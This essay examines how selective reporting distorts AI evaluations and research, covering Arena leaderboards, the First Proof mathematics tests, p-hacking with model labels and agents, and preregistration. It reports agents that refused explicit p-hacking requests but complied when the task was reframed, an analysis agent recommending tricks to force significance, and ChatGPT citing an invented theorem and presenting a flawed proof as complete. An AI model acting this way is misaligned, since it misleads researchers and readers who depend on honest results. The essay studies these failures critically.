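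The label indicates that a score may move, but not whether the model was the only candidate or the best of 27. The lucky votes also stay in the score. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, an expected 13-point boost from luck falls only to about 8 points. Counting only votes cast after the company chose the model would remove the boost. Arena can already filter votes by date. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

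The changelog's entries from September 2025 to late October 2026 include no cap on private variants and no requirement to publish the scores of unreleased ones, though a changelog doesn't necessarily list every rule. In 2025, LMArena defended publishing scores only for publicly available models by saying that people can check those results by trying the models themselves.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

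Singh and colleagues want Arena to permanently publish every private variant's score, bar companies from withdrawing a score once testing has begun, and limit the number of private variants.

Publishing all the scores would help readers most, because they need to know how many variants a company tested and how far apart the scores were to tell luck from a better model. Companies might object that this exposes unfinished products, but Arena could wait until the launch and list the unreleased variants by codename. Arena could enforce this rule without relying on companies to report their attempts honestly, because it runs the contests and stores the votes. However, Arena is now a business that offers evaluation to AI companies, and strict rules might drive some of them away.

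If results had to be published only at launch, a company could test ten models, dislike all the results, release none of them and start again under new codenames. A ban on withdrawal would prevent this, but it would have to apply from the first vote.

The effect of a cap depends on how Arena words it. In one place, Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three variants "tested concurrently", but a company could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. Their other wording, a fixed number for each model launch, would work better. If the variants were equally good, a limit of three per launch would cut the expected boost from 13 points to about 5.

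A cap would also limit how much of the volunteers' data one company can collect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

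Companies could get around all these rules by comparing variants elsewhere, for example with paid raters, and entering only the winner on Arena. Lucky votes in that comparison wouldn't inflate the winner's Arena rating, because the rating would come entirely from later votes that played no part in choosing it. The company could still pick a variant that flatters people, though. The rules also wouldn't have prevented the Maverick confusion, because they don't require a check that the model on the leaderboard is the one the company is releasing.

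### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 3 models with charts of their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3 and Grok 3 mini 90.8 when each model answered every problem 64 times and its most common answer counted. With a single answer per problem, they scored 77.3 and 82. An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had compared the 64-answer scores with a single-answer score of 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was higher than either Grok model's single-answer score.

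A majority vote like this is a legitimate method, and a customer willing to pay for 64 answers would care about the higher score. xAI's mistake was to compare its own models' scores from 64 attempts with the rival's score from one.

xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin called the accusation completely wrong, and LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* quotes the reply "We just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published similar charts, but Tech Edition (2025) notes that these mainly compared OpenAI's models with one another. An independent researcher then drew up a chart showing nearly every model's 64-answer score. A fair chart could use either method, as long as every model got the same number of attempts, and showing both would let readers see how much each model gained from the extra 63.

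## First Proof: three rounds of testing AI on unpublished mathematics

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Critics objected that AI companies were choosing their own test conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated the problem with an imaginary team leader who gives six students several days instead of a few hours, lets them work together, and hands in only the best of their solutions. If none is good enough, the leader withdraws the team and nobody learns that it took part. Tao argued that results obtained under self-chosen conditions could not fairly be compared with one another or with human contestants' scores.

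In early 2026, a group of mathematicians started First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never been public. It ran three rounds that year, in February, June and October. The organisers changed the rules each time, mostly in ways that gave entrants less control over which attempts the public saw.

### February: sealed answers, unsupervised attempts

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

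Encryption kept the answers away from AI systems that can search the web. It also committed the organisers to their answers before they saw what the AI systems produced.

The entrants had no similar restrictions. They could use any system, try as often as they liked, get help from mathematicians and choose which attempts to publish. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but had no way to enforce this, and they set no formal grading scheme. They were stricter in their own trials of public models, giving each system only one attempt per question even though they expected more interaction to produce better answers.

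AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. This total takes the best result on each problem from an unknown number of attempts, because people didn't have to report failures. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases couldn't tell how much a mathematician had guided the system.

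OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company ran an unreleased model on all ten problems while the model was still in training, so it was testing a series of versions. An early version solved problems 9 and 10. The company believes later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange drafts to check and polish the text. For some problems, OpenAI presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The company conceded that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

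This account is good evidence that a model working with OpenAI's researchers could prove some research-level results. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed alone, because the researchers steered it and chose among its attempts.

OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought its proofs for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were very likely correct. These proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, which experts can misjudge, whereas a computer-checked proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it.

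Picking the best attempt by eye makes such misjudgements more likely. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in ten of its attempts produces a wrong proof that would convince a reviewer. Ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one such proof. Extra attempts help on problems the model can solve, but on the others they mostly give the reviewer more chances to be fooled.

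### June: the organisers run every system

For the second batch, the organisers decided to run all the tests themselves because they saw no other way to be certain about prompts and human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

The organizers began by collecting solved but unpublished problems, with proofs of up to eight pages, from other mathematicians. These contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before the test, each also wrote a statement about how new and difficult the solution was, which made it harder to call a problem easy just because a machine had solved it.

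Some of these statements included predictions. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a decades-old conjecture about paper Möbius bands, having published a proof of the original in 2025. He wrote that a correct solution unlike the existing one would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. The contributors of problem 8 gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly, but none of the four systems passed.

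In late April, the contributors tried their problems on several public models. The organisers dropped two problems after a model found a published result that largely settled them. None of the models solved any of the ten remaining problems, so the final set was probably harder for AI than a typical sample of research questions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.

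Entrants had to submit a program, known as a harness, that called AI models available to the public by 28 May. A harness can call a model many times, divide a problem into steps and have one model check another's work. Each harness had to accept all ten problems at once, work without further human input and finish within 24 hours. It could use any number of tokens, but had to log every token the models received or produced, including their reasoning. Entrants also had to let First Proof publish the code, the logs and all the answers.

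Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each system on a fresh cloud computer under their own account. They supplied a file containing the problems and collected the output when the program finished or reached the 24-hour limit. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". The harnesses ran on First Proof's machines, but they called models on servers the organisers didn't control.

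Thirty specialists then graded the solutions, with two or three reading each one. The organisers hid the systems' names from the referees by replacing them with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Correcting an error counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust a specialist to do it without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations alone.

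First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. It spends the money on creating problems and assessing solutions, not on paying its editors or directors. On 10 June it published the referee reports and the reasons for each decision, so outsiders can look for signs of favouritism.

| System | Developer | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of model use |
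|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led from ETH Zurich | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

(Terence Tao was a member of the UCLA team.)

The referees graded 39 solutions and passed 17. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. Like February's "at least six", seven is a total across all systems, but this time readers know how many submissions it came from and can read the 22 that didn't pass.

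On problem 4, ChatGPT easily derived the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove. On problem 5, ChatGPT presented its proof as complete, but it contained an error that, according to the organisers, a non-expert would find hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a method that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. An entrant choosing what to publish could have shown ProofCouncil's proof and left out ChatGPT's two failed attempts.

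No human sat the test, although *Nature* reported the results under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The contributors offered only problems they had already solved, so mathematicians were certain to score ten out of ten. The problems had also taken them very different amounts of time. Problem 6 took its contributors four to five months of serious work, and two AI systems solved it in a run of less than a day. Guth estimated that problem 4 took about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress on it.

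### The second try at problem 6

The one-shot rule caused trouble on problem 6. ProofCouncil produced no answer because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered the same problem on a separate retry, and the referees rated that answer essentially flawless.

Repeating a request after a server error is harmless if nobody has seen an answer, but every entrant should get the same allowance. ChatGPT got a retry, without which it would have passed four problems instead of five. ProofCouncil did not get one. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the affected problem, which might have brought its total to seven. Princeton's team also reported that a timing fault had corrupted at least four of its harness's calls to the model. First Proof could avoid such disputes by stating in advance which failures qualify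 for a retry and how many retries are allowed.

Because of the missing answer, later reports of the June results are inconsistent. Howlett (2026), in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got "six or seven" problems basically right. First Proof's (2026) press release on the third batch said that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch. That implies a score of seven in June, but ProofCouncil's official score was six, so the comparison is correct only if the answer it never produced counts as a success.

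### October: losing points for wrong proofs

In June, UCLA's system and ChatGPT received the same rejection on problem 5, even though UCLA's system acknowledged a gap in its proof and ChatGPT presented a false proof as complete. A false claim of completeness does more harm because an expert may have to spend hours finding the error.

The third batch therefore introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours each and no human input. Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a blank scored zero, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct.

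First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model, which the organisers tested directly. Siege is Anthropic's harness for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. ProofCouncil and MerLean come from independent teams and mainly use OpenAI's models. Humanize uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. First Proof's press release gives the correct counts for ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and Humanize. The counts for MerLean and Siege come from the organisers' full report, as cited in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

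| System | Correct | Submitted but not correct | Declined | Total at +1 or −1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The last column simplifies the official score. It gives every correct proof 1 point and every other submission −1, whereas the referees could also award scores in between.

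Under this simplified rule, a system whose proof is right with probability p has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 if it submits the proof. Declining scores zero, so the system should submit only if p is above one half.

| Chance the proof is right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 1 point | Best choice when errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
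| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | Decline |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | Submit |

The break-even point depends on how harshly referees mark. It falls to one third if a flawed proof typically scores −0.5 and a correct one scores 1. If errors carry no penalty, a system should submit every proof, however unlikely it is to be correct.

Siege was right on three of the five problems it attempted, so its submissions raised its simplified total overall. Submitting the other five would have raised the total further only if at least three of those proofs had been correct. The run involved no human input, so Siege's software decided to decline them. The published results show every problem left blank, whereas the team leader in Tao's example could withdraw without leaving a record.

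A system that misjudges its reliability does badly under this rule. If it is 70% confident in each of a group of proofs but only 40% are correct, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.4 points per submission, but it loses an average of 0.2. The rule shows only whether a system's confidence is above the break-even point, whereas the proper scoring rules used in forecasting reward stating the exact probability.

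First Proof's publicity partly undermines the incentive to hold back doubtful proofs. Its press release headline announced that frontier systems, meaning the leading companies' best models and the harnesses built on them, had solved "up to 9/10 problems". A count of correct answers treats a wrong proof the same as a blank. MerLean beats Siege four to three by that count but finishes three points behind under the simplified rule. A company that cares mainly about the headline would still do best to submit every proof. Putting the total score in the headline would remove that incentive.

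### Comparing one batch with another

The press release also stated that frontier systems had improved since June. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems then, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven in October. The newer model may well be better, but these scores can't show by how much, because the problems were different and the page limit for human proofs had risen from eight to twelve. The organisers had also replaced the four verdicts with an average score and started penalising wrong proofs.

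Luck also affects scores when each system attempts each of ten problems only once. A system with an 80% chance on every problem would score seven or lower about 32% of the time and nine or higher about 38% of the time. Its score could easily move by two points between batches without its ability changing.

Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system faces the same problems, but they are still uncertain. In October, ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra did not, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil did not. If the two systems had been equally likely to win each of those four, a split of three to one or wider would have occurred 62.5% of the time. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed and did at least as well on every other problem it answered, which adds some support for its lead. Conditions also differed among the five systems in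 October. According to Jiang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web and the other two could not.

First Proof could measure progress better by running an older system on each new set of problems. It has published the code of June's harnesses. If the models those harnesses used are still available, June's ProofCouncil could attempt October's problems under October's rules. This would show how much of the change in results between rounds came from the systems and how much from the problems.

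### How many attempts fit into one shot?

One shot means that the organisers run a system once. Within that run, a harness can draw hundreds of samples and submit the one its software selects. ProofCouncil has models from several companies check and improve a draft before submitting it. This is best-of-n under a fixed rule, and it is legitimate as long as readers understand that the score belongs to the whole system. In June, ProofCouncil solved six problems, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved five with a single request for each problem, so it would have been wrong to credit that model alone with all six.

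Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics. They recommend evaluating the whole workflow, including the version of each component, the resources it used and any human intervention.

In October, running ProofCouncil on ten problems cost $1,888 and running GPT-6 Astra cost $36, so the harness cost about 52 times as much and solved two more problems. The organisers worry that such costs could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. A mathematician deciding which system to use needs both figures, and First Proof can provide them because it requires every system to keep logs. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this comparison for its "few attempts" in February.

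Developers can also try many designs before the test and enter only the best. The ETH team prepared for June by asking mathematicians for practice problems, and received 30 within days. Selecting a design this way doesn't inflate the score, because it happens before the team sees the test problems, but the score doesn't show how much work went into developing the system.

Once First Proof publishes its problems, anyone can attempt them under looser conditions. In September, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, also mostly at UCLA, ran a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems. They switched off web access because the solutions were already public. Ansatz fully solved eight problems within the original time limit, according to its own AI verifier. It solved a ninth after the researchers lifted the limit and made it consult a model about its approach. They also counted a partial answer to problem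 3 as a pass, for a total of ten. Counting it is defensible, because First Proof's referees had passed an incomplete answer from ProofCouncil, and the problem's contributors had settled only part of the question.

The grading is a bigger problem. In a separate test of Ansatz, the AI workers that wrote the mathematical claims also judged them, and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The researchers didn't choose those 206 at random, so the true error rate is unknown, but the result is a good reason not to let a system grade its own work. No expert has graded Ansatz's solutions to the October problems, though its own verifier accepted nine of them. Jiang and colleagues disclose the extensions and interventions, and warn that their totals can't be ranked alongside the referees' scores.

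### The cost of excluding unreleased models

In June, the rule that models had to be public kept out Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large AI company to take part. Castelvecchi reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal AI tests, wants the companies' internal models included to find out "where the actual frontier currently is".

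Howlett reports that in February the companies' internal efforts far outperformed their public models. In May, weeks before the second batch's results came out, an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Anyone who took June's best score of six out of ten as the limit of AI's mathematical ability would have underestimated it.

The organisers instead wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could use themselves, given enough money. Public access also makes the results easier to check, because anyone can download a harness, pay for the same models and run it on other problems. When only the developer can run a model, outsiders have to trust the developer that the tested model is the one it later describes or sells.

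Testing internal models in a separate category would be more informative than leaving them out. A company could give First Proof temporary access, register the exact version before the organisers send any problems, and accept the same time limit and anonymous grading. First Proof would have to publish every score, even if the company never released the model. Otherwise a company could enter several internal models and reveal only the best, as companies can on Arena. Some companies would probably refuse, since a poor result would become public before they had decided whether to release the model.

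## Research results from repeated AI runs, and preregistration

First Proof's organisers ran every system themselves, so entrants could not choose among their attempts. In most research, though, the same people ask the question, run the analysis and decide what to publish. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of data with no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. Researchers who keep trying analyses until one is significant, and report only that one, are p-hacking.

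Many social scientists now use language models to label data, which gives them a new way to search for significant results. A model might read 10,000 sentences from party manifestos and mark each as economically left-wing or right-wing. Paying people to relabel the sentences would be slow and expensive, but a researcher can reword the prompt and have a model produce a new set of labels cheaply. Each set gives the researcher another chance of a significant result.

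### How often do a model's labels lead to wrong conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They collected 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, with the human labels and separately with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels didn't, produced none where the human labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

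The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases with no real difference, about five times the rate a significance test should allow. The labels also missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%.

These figures don't mean that a third of published findings based on model labels are wrong. The researchers generated about half of the hypotheses by splitting texts according to whether they contained a keyword, and they treated the human labels as correct after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, since more capable models made fewer errors. But the gains were already shrinking, and moving from an 8-billion-parameter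 Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one reduced the error rate only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

Producing a false result on purpose was much easier. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A researcher could also have hidden 98.1% of the real differences and reversed 68.3% of them. Baumann and colleagues searched at least 90 combinations per task, although they write that a handful of reworded prompts is enough. They could produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses with only the seven best models, which still allow at least 35 combinations.

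They ran every model at temperature zero, so these differences came mainly from the choice of model and prompt. A reader who reruns the published combination will probably get much the same result, but won't learn how many other combinations the researcher tried.

### Which corrections helped?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to reduce accidental errors. Simply mixing human labels with a model's labels left false positives at 30% or more. Analysing 100 human labels alone reduced false positives to about 10%. A statistical correction that uses the human labels to estimate and adjust for the model's mistakes achieved the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

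However, corrections of this kind also led to more missed real effects, raising the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simple mixing. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the best overall result, but still led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. Researchers who can afford that many labels may have little need for the model.

Better prompts helped little. In a regression on the causes of error, giving the model examples or more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Results near the 5% significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. A researcher who stops at the first barely significant result will therefore tend to publish the kind of result most likely to be wrong.

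### AI agents that run the whole analysis

AI agents can also choose the variables, write the code, fit the statistical models and draft the report. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that such agents reach different conclusions when given the same data and hypothesis, much as human research teams do. An operator who runs several agents can therefore choose among their conclusions.

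Whether an agent will search for a desired result depends partly on how the operator asks. In a 2026 Stanford report, Asher and colleagues tested whether the coding agents Claude Code and Codex would p-hack. According to their research group's summary in Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, the models refused explicit requests but complied immediately when the researchers presented the same task as legitimate exploration.

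*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a weaker effect. The researchers told agents to choose whichever of several defensible analyses gave the result closest to a hypothesis that immigration has a negative effect. In 20 runs, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that chance could explain. The instruction mainly changed Claude Code's conclusion about whether the estimates supported the hypothesis. Codex's estimates barely moved towards the hypothesis, but in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1, it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant.

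Agents can also drift towards a result without being asked to find it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

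The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round and moved apart as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, two agents found almost the same small negative effect of immigration. The agent with anti-immigration views treated the result as evidence for its position. The other added controls in case differences between countries were distorting the estimate. Both responses are reasonable, which makes the bias hard to spot. The agents' final choices widened the gap further.

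On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in an earlier study. A smaller gap appeared even in data scrambled to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Reading the final reports would not have revealed this search. Another AI system reviewed the 160 analyses for major errors in method and passed 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training checked 40, and a majority approved 31 of those, although they often disagreed.

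Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents run many plausible analyses and calculating the share of results that are at least as extreme as the published one. They call this share the m-value. When they applied it to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, which suggests some selection. But the agents decide which analyses are plausible, and people might reasonably choose a different set.

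People already use agents at work to search for significant results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. One user wrote that removing a particular date would make the result significant, and asked for a valid reason to remove it. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended such tricks. The team now audits completed sessions for them, which it can do because it keeps the conversations.

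### What medicine learned from preregistration

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their question, data and planned analysis before seeing the results. Medicine has the longest experience with it. Drug trials often measure many outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths, so researchers who name their main outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever looks best.

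*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

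The comparison can't establish that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin state. Many other things changed around 2000. For example, routine heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the government funder became more closely involved in designing trials. Because registration changed completely at the same date, the data can't separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

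The timing of registration is another weakness. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened to the public, so some must have registered after they had begun. Even a trial that registered before publication could have done so after researchers had seen data.

The later trials themselves provide stronger evidence, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half the trials could have reported a success, close to the 57% that did before 2000. Earlier researchers therefore had a real opportunity to select outcomes this way, though nobody knows how often they did.

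Registration doesn't stop researchers from publishing something different from what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against each trial's protocol or register entry. Researchers may have good reasons to change which outcomes they report, so the team counted a change as a fault only if the article didn't disclose it.

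Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying so. All five journals had endorsed guidelines requiring authors to disclose such changes. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter.

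These counts show that a register works only if someone compares the report with it. Editors and peer reviewers had access to the plans, yet the discrepancies were still published. Each comparison took one to seven hours, and few people have a reason to volunteer that time. The counts don't show how many of the trials reached a wrong conclusion, because the team deliberately didn't judge whether each change mattered.

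### Preregistration when the model already exists

Because a language model is available at any time, a researcher can try 50 prompts in private and then preregister the one that worked, just as an operator can rehearse a question before asking it in a logged system. In a drug trial, by contrast, there are no results until patients have taken the drug.

To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister a plan for a model that hasn't been released yet. The plan lists which companies' models qualify, and the researcher must use the first qualifying model released afterwards. For the models in the study, the median wait would have been about ten days.

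They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, on two tasks with known answers. The first was to identify AI-written reviews among 100 from 2020, which they assumed people had written. The second was to judge from pairs of food diaries whether people ate fewer calories on the second day, which was true about half the time. Of the 23 combinations that gave a misleading result on the first task, 17 did not do so on the next model. The same was true of 32 of 44 on the second task, and of 6 of 7 in a preregistered test on a newly released model.

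The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as misleading if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, although statistical significance with 100 diary pairs would require 59%. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. About 69% of such results would therefore disappear in a fresh set of guesses, close to the 73% observed. The method still works as intended, since lucky results should disappear on a fresh test, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it stops prompts that push every model in the same direction.

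A researcher could also register several plans and mention only the one that succeeded, much as a forecaster can publish hashes of opposite answers. Readers need to be able to see every plan the researcher registered for the question.

### A timestamped study from October 2026

Gracia (2026) preregistered a study, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, in which AI systems were both the subject and the tool. The European Union publishes corrections to mistakes in its laws, and Gracia checked whether the mistakes remain in data used to train language models. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 corrected passages still had the error. Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about such passages. When a model committed to one version, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time.

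Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, data, method and expected result, then hashed the plan and scripts. A free service recorded the hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This proves that the files existed by that time.

The public record came before the first results for four steps and 5 to 22 minutes after them for the other three, so the only evidence that those three plans came first is Gracia's own logs. The delay may be innocent, since a hash has to wait for Bitcoin's next block of records, and a new block is added only about every ten minutes. But a few minutes is long enough to see a result and adjust a short plan. Waiting for the record before starting the run would have removed the doubt.

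Even for the other four steps, the timestamp shows only the latest time at which the plan could have been written. The time of the first results still comes from Gracia's logs. The datasets were already public, so the timestamp can't rule out an earlier, unrecorded look at them. Gracia acknowledges making some predictions when part of the result was already known, and describes the benefit as "traceability, not bold predictions".

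That traceability is useful because the paper lists its departures from the plans. The rule for finding errors in the legal dataset failed its first accuracy check, with 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia changed the rule after reading the failures and didn't timestamp the new version, which then got 30 of 30 on a fresh sample. The headline figure of 1,989 depends on the changed rule. Gracia also replaced a planned review by a lawyer with one by ChatGPT and Gemini, which had access to the earlier classifications. Gracia predicted that a model trained on legal texts would prefer the erroneous versions more often than its base model did, but reported that it didn't.

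Readers can weigh these changes because Gracia disclosed them and deposited the plans, logs and outputs, but someone independent still has to compare these records. Independent review is especially important here because one AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and classifying and most of the checks, and because Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

### What a plan for AI runs should fix

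Thomas and colleagues provide a template that covers the model, prompt, settings, data, invalid answers and statistical test. A plan should also state how many times the model will answer each item and how the researcher will combine the answers. Suppose a model labels a post five times and calls it hostile three times. The post counts as hostile under a majority vote, but not under a rule that requires all five labels to be hostile. Across thousands of posts, switching between these rules could create or remove a significant result.

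| What to fix | What a researcher could do if it is left open |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, or a rule for choosing a future one | Try several models and report the most favourable |
| Full prompt, including examples and standing instructions | Reword it until the result appears |
| Settings, such as temperature and items per request | Adjust them after seeing the labels |
| Number of runs per item | Keep running until the answers look right |
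| Rule for combining the runs | Switch between a majority, an average and unanimity |
| Treatment of invalid answers | Rerun or drop only the inconvenient ones |
| Data, main outcome and statistical test | Remove bad days or switch outcomes |

The preregistration plan should identify the model version by a dated release where the provider offers one. It should also disclose any trial runs the researcher has already done. Trial runs are often necessary because a good labelling prompt can't be written without testing, but the researcher can do them on texts that the final analysis won't use.

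A researcher who finds a better prompt after preregistering can still use it. They can report the planned result first, then add the new result, labelled as exploratory, with the number of prompts they tried.

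## Chat logs as evidence in court

Parties to a lawsuit rarely have anything like a preregistered plan. They argue over outputs that already exist, and each side has reason to pick the ones that help it. But the opposing side wants to expose that selection, and a judge can order either side to hand over its records.

### Tens of thousands of attempts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build products such as ChatGPT. With its complaint, the newspaper filed 100 examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) replied that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these results. OpenAI also said that the Times had fed the model parts of the articles it wanted back, and complained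 that the newspaper had not disclosed its settings or whether it had given the model a standing instruction to reproduce articles word for word.

The number of attempts hardly matters if the question is whether GPT-4 had memorised the articles. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each word, its chance of guessing 100 in a row would be about one in 10^30, so 50,000 attempts would make no practical difference. The contents of the prompt matter more, because only words that the Times had not supplied are evidence of memorisation.

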